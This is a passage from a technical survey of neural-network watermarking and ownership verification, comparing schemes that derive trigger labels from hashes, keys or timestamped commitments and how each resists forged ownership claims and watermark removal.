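| Decision threshold | Matches needed | Chance per attempt | Average time at a billion attempts a second |
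|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31 | 6 in a billion | 0.2 seconds |
| 50% | 51 | 6 × 10⁻²⁵ | 50 million years |
| 61.5% | 62 | 1 × 10⁻³⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁹ years |

The randomness comes from the hash, so the judge can be sure that an independent model will match the labels only by chance, whatever images the forger submits, including adversarial examples that transfer perfectly. Forged triggers would match about 10% of the labels instead of 94%, so the judge can set a threshold well above 10% that fine-tuned copies still exceed. A threshold of 30% is too low with 100 triggers, but with 1,000 triggers it would be safer than a threshold of 61.5% with 100.

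Kallas and Furon designed this against someone who steals a model and then invents a key. It should work equally well against an accuser who prepares in advance, since neither attacker can control the labels. Their experiments measure how well the watermark survives, so only the calculation supports the protection against forgery.

A CIFAR-10 model returned the expected labels for 37 of 40 triggers (92.5%). The chance of that many matches is about 1 in 2¹¹⁰. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most 0.66 percentage points across the tests. Fine-tuning lowered trigger accuracy by at most 3.9 points, but the learning rate was very small, and Lee and colleagues nearly erased another watermark made of relabelled images by fine-tuning on fresh data. Compressing the inputs as JPEG files reduced trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 32 points and ordinary accuracy by 6.4 points.

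The blind watermark could use the same rule. The owner would finish training the encoder, produce all the triggers, hash them together, and then train the classifier on the resulting labels. The encoder would have to train without its label penalty, which carried little weight anyway. The triggers would still need to look ordinary so that thieves can't filter them out, but rejecting a false ownership claim would no longer depend on how they look.

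Schemes that give every trigger the same label are harder to convert. Fingerprints are also harder to convert because their honest owners, like forgers, adjust images to fit a finished model. A rule that redraws the labels after each adjustment would stop both the owners and the forgers.

### Other ways to use a key

DAWN also computes labels from a key, but it has to tolerate small changes to the image. Otherwise a customer who is stealing the model could send two nearly identical images, notice that the answers differ, and discard both. This tolerance also helps a forger, who can usually perturb an image without changing its label. Liu and colleagues found that more than 88% of adversarial examples kept their label, and a forger can discard the rest.

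*Solving the Capsulation Attack against Backdoor-based Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (2022) argues that triggers are fully hidden only if they have exactly the same distribution as ordinary data, so the best triggers are ordinary data. Because such images cannot carry the owner's mark, the scheme proves the owner's identity through a chain of hashes. The owner submits the triggers in random order and reveals the correct order after the judge has recorded the answers. The first label depends on the key and the first trigger, and the result feeds into the next step. If later labels also depend only on what came before them in the chain, a forger could get them right one at a time, in about ten attempts each. A hash of the whole set would prevent this.

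Some schemes fix part of the image too. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the owner signs a known piece of text with a private key, and hashes of the signature determine a pixel pattern and a label. The judge checks the signature and regenerates the pattern and label. The photographs under the pattern can still be manipulated, so the judge should supply them. The pattern sets the affected pixels to extreme values, so the change falls far outside any small norm ball.

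*Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2022) goes further and generates the whole trigger and its label from the key, so a forger can only try one key after another. The codes that produce the trigger images form a one-way sequence, so the owner can reveal some triggers in one dispute and keep the others secret for the next. But whether the images could pass for a customer's photographs depends entirely on the generator.

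*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) gives each user of a model a separate trigger set that works only with that user's signature, mainly so that the owner can trace a leak. A judge could use this as a control by requiring the triggers to fail on the suspect's model when the signature is wrong. An independent model has not learned to check signatures, so adversarial examples should fool it equally often whether the signature is right or wrong.

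A judge who can inspect the suspect model's weights can verify ownership without triggers. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2025) store a string of bits in the weights. In older schemes of this kind, a false claimant could invent a string and then compute a key that extracts it from the unchanged weights. Here the string is a hash of the key, so changing the key also changes the string that must be extracted. The string also determines which weights carry it, which makes it harder for a thief to overwrite. Liu and colleagues regard watermarks in the weights as easy to remove, but Yao, Song and Jin report that theirs survives fine-tuning and pruning on 13 architectures.

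*CHIP* (2025) binds a "passport", a secret input that some of the model's layers need, to a hash. Attackers embedded their own signature in a ResNet-18 and passed one of the checks with more than 95% accuracy, but their false claims were still detectable. Both methods require access that a thief running an online service will not give voluntarily, though a court might order it.

### What dates can settle

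A hash of all the triggers resists forgery even after the fact, but most other schemes need the triggers to be dated. *Forging the Unforgeable* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that without a date, the accused party can forge triggers. In the case it studies, the owner of a public dataset adds a pattern to a tenth of the images and gives those images the same class label. A model trained on the data learns the pattern, and the owner later tests for it.

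The trainer of such a model waits until the owner makes a claim, then searches the dataset for images with unusual high-frequency detail. This check identified marked images with 90.2% accuracy for the simplest pattern and over 99% for five others. The trainer removes the marked images and trains a clean model on the rest. Finally, a small generator learns to make a new pattern that looks different from the owner's but works the same way. It makes the accused model output the owner's label but doesn't affect the clean model.

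On CIFAR-10, the owners' patterns worked 93 to 100% of the time and the forged ones 97 to 100%. Neither worked on clean models. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that if two patterns produce the same distribution of responses, any statistic a judge computes from those responses also has the same distribution for both, so no test of behaviour alone can tell which pattern is the original. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a forger will find such a pattern, but the experiments suggest that finding one is easy.

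A forged trigger casts doubt on who owns the dataset, but a careful judge might notice that it doesn't explain why the accused model responds to the owner's pattern, which an independent model would ignore. The owner can settle the question more simply by publishing a dated hash of the pattern before releasing the dataset, since a forgery can only have a later date. Li, Liu and colleagues say owners seldom register such a hash because of the cost and trouble.

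*MeMark* (2026) tests a watermark for spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, against a dishonest claimant. The claimant has full access to a finished model and searches for a key that already fits it. By optimising only the trigger, the claimant matched 18 of 32 bits in the network's internal states, hardly better than the 16 expected from guessing. A second check reads bits from the model's preference between pairs of tokens. Being free to choose those pairs let the claimant go from 16 matches to all 32. So *MeMark*, too, requires a commitment made before the model's release.

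A commitment does not stop forgers who prepare their evidence in advance, and it encourages bulk registration. *MeMark* warns that registering many keys raises the chance that one of them will fit a later model. Even if each comparison had only a one-in-a-billion chance of a match, testing a million registered signatures against a thousand independent models would produce one match on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. A register should therefore charge for entries or limit them, and show the judge how many the accuser has made.

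### Where indistinguishability is still needed

The table separates the two purposes of triggers that look ordinary, keeping frauds out and keeping thieves from noticing the test.

| Remedy | Needs indistinguishability to keep forgeries out? | Needs it to prevent evasion? | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance limit alone | Yes | Yes | Transferable adversarial examples inside the ball |
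| Adversarial training of the suspect's model | Partly: the distance limit rules out a larger ε | Yes | Forgeries made on robust stand-in models |
| Judge's own independent models | No | Yes | Triggers tuned to fail on the judge's models |
| Triggers made by the judge | No | Yes | Leaks; for fingerprints, a manipulated source model |
| Proof of correct generation | No | Yes | Images optimised before the proof begins |
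| Signed queries | No | Little: the triggers are customers' own queries | A customer who works with the accuser |
| Registered signature (FIT-Print) | No | Yes | Signatures that unrelated models produce anyway |
| Labels from a hash of each trigger | No | Yes | Single-pixel changes, about ten attempts per trigger |
| Labels from one hash of all triggers | No | Yes | Brute force, if the threshold is too low |
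| Triggers and labels generated from a key | No | Yes, and generated images may stand out | Trying many keys |
| Watermark in the weights | No | No: there are no trigger queries | A suspect who refuses access |
| Timestamped commitment | No | Yes | Forgeries prepared and dated in advance |
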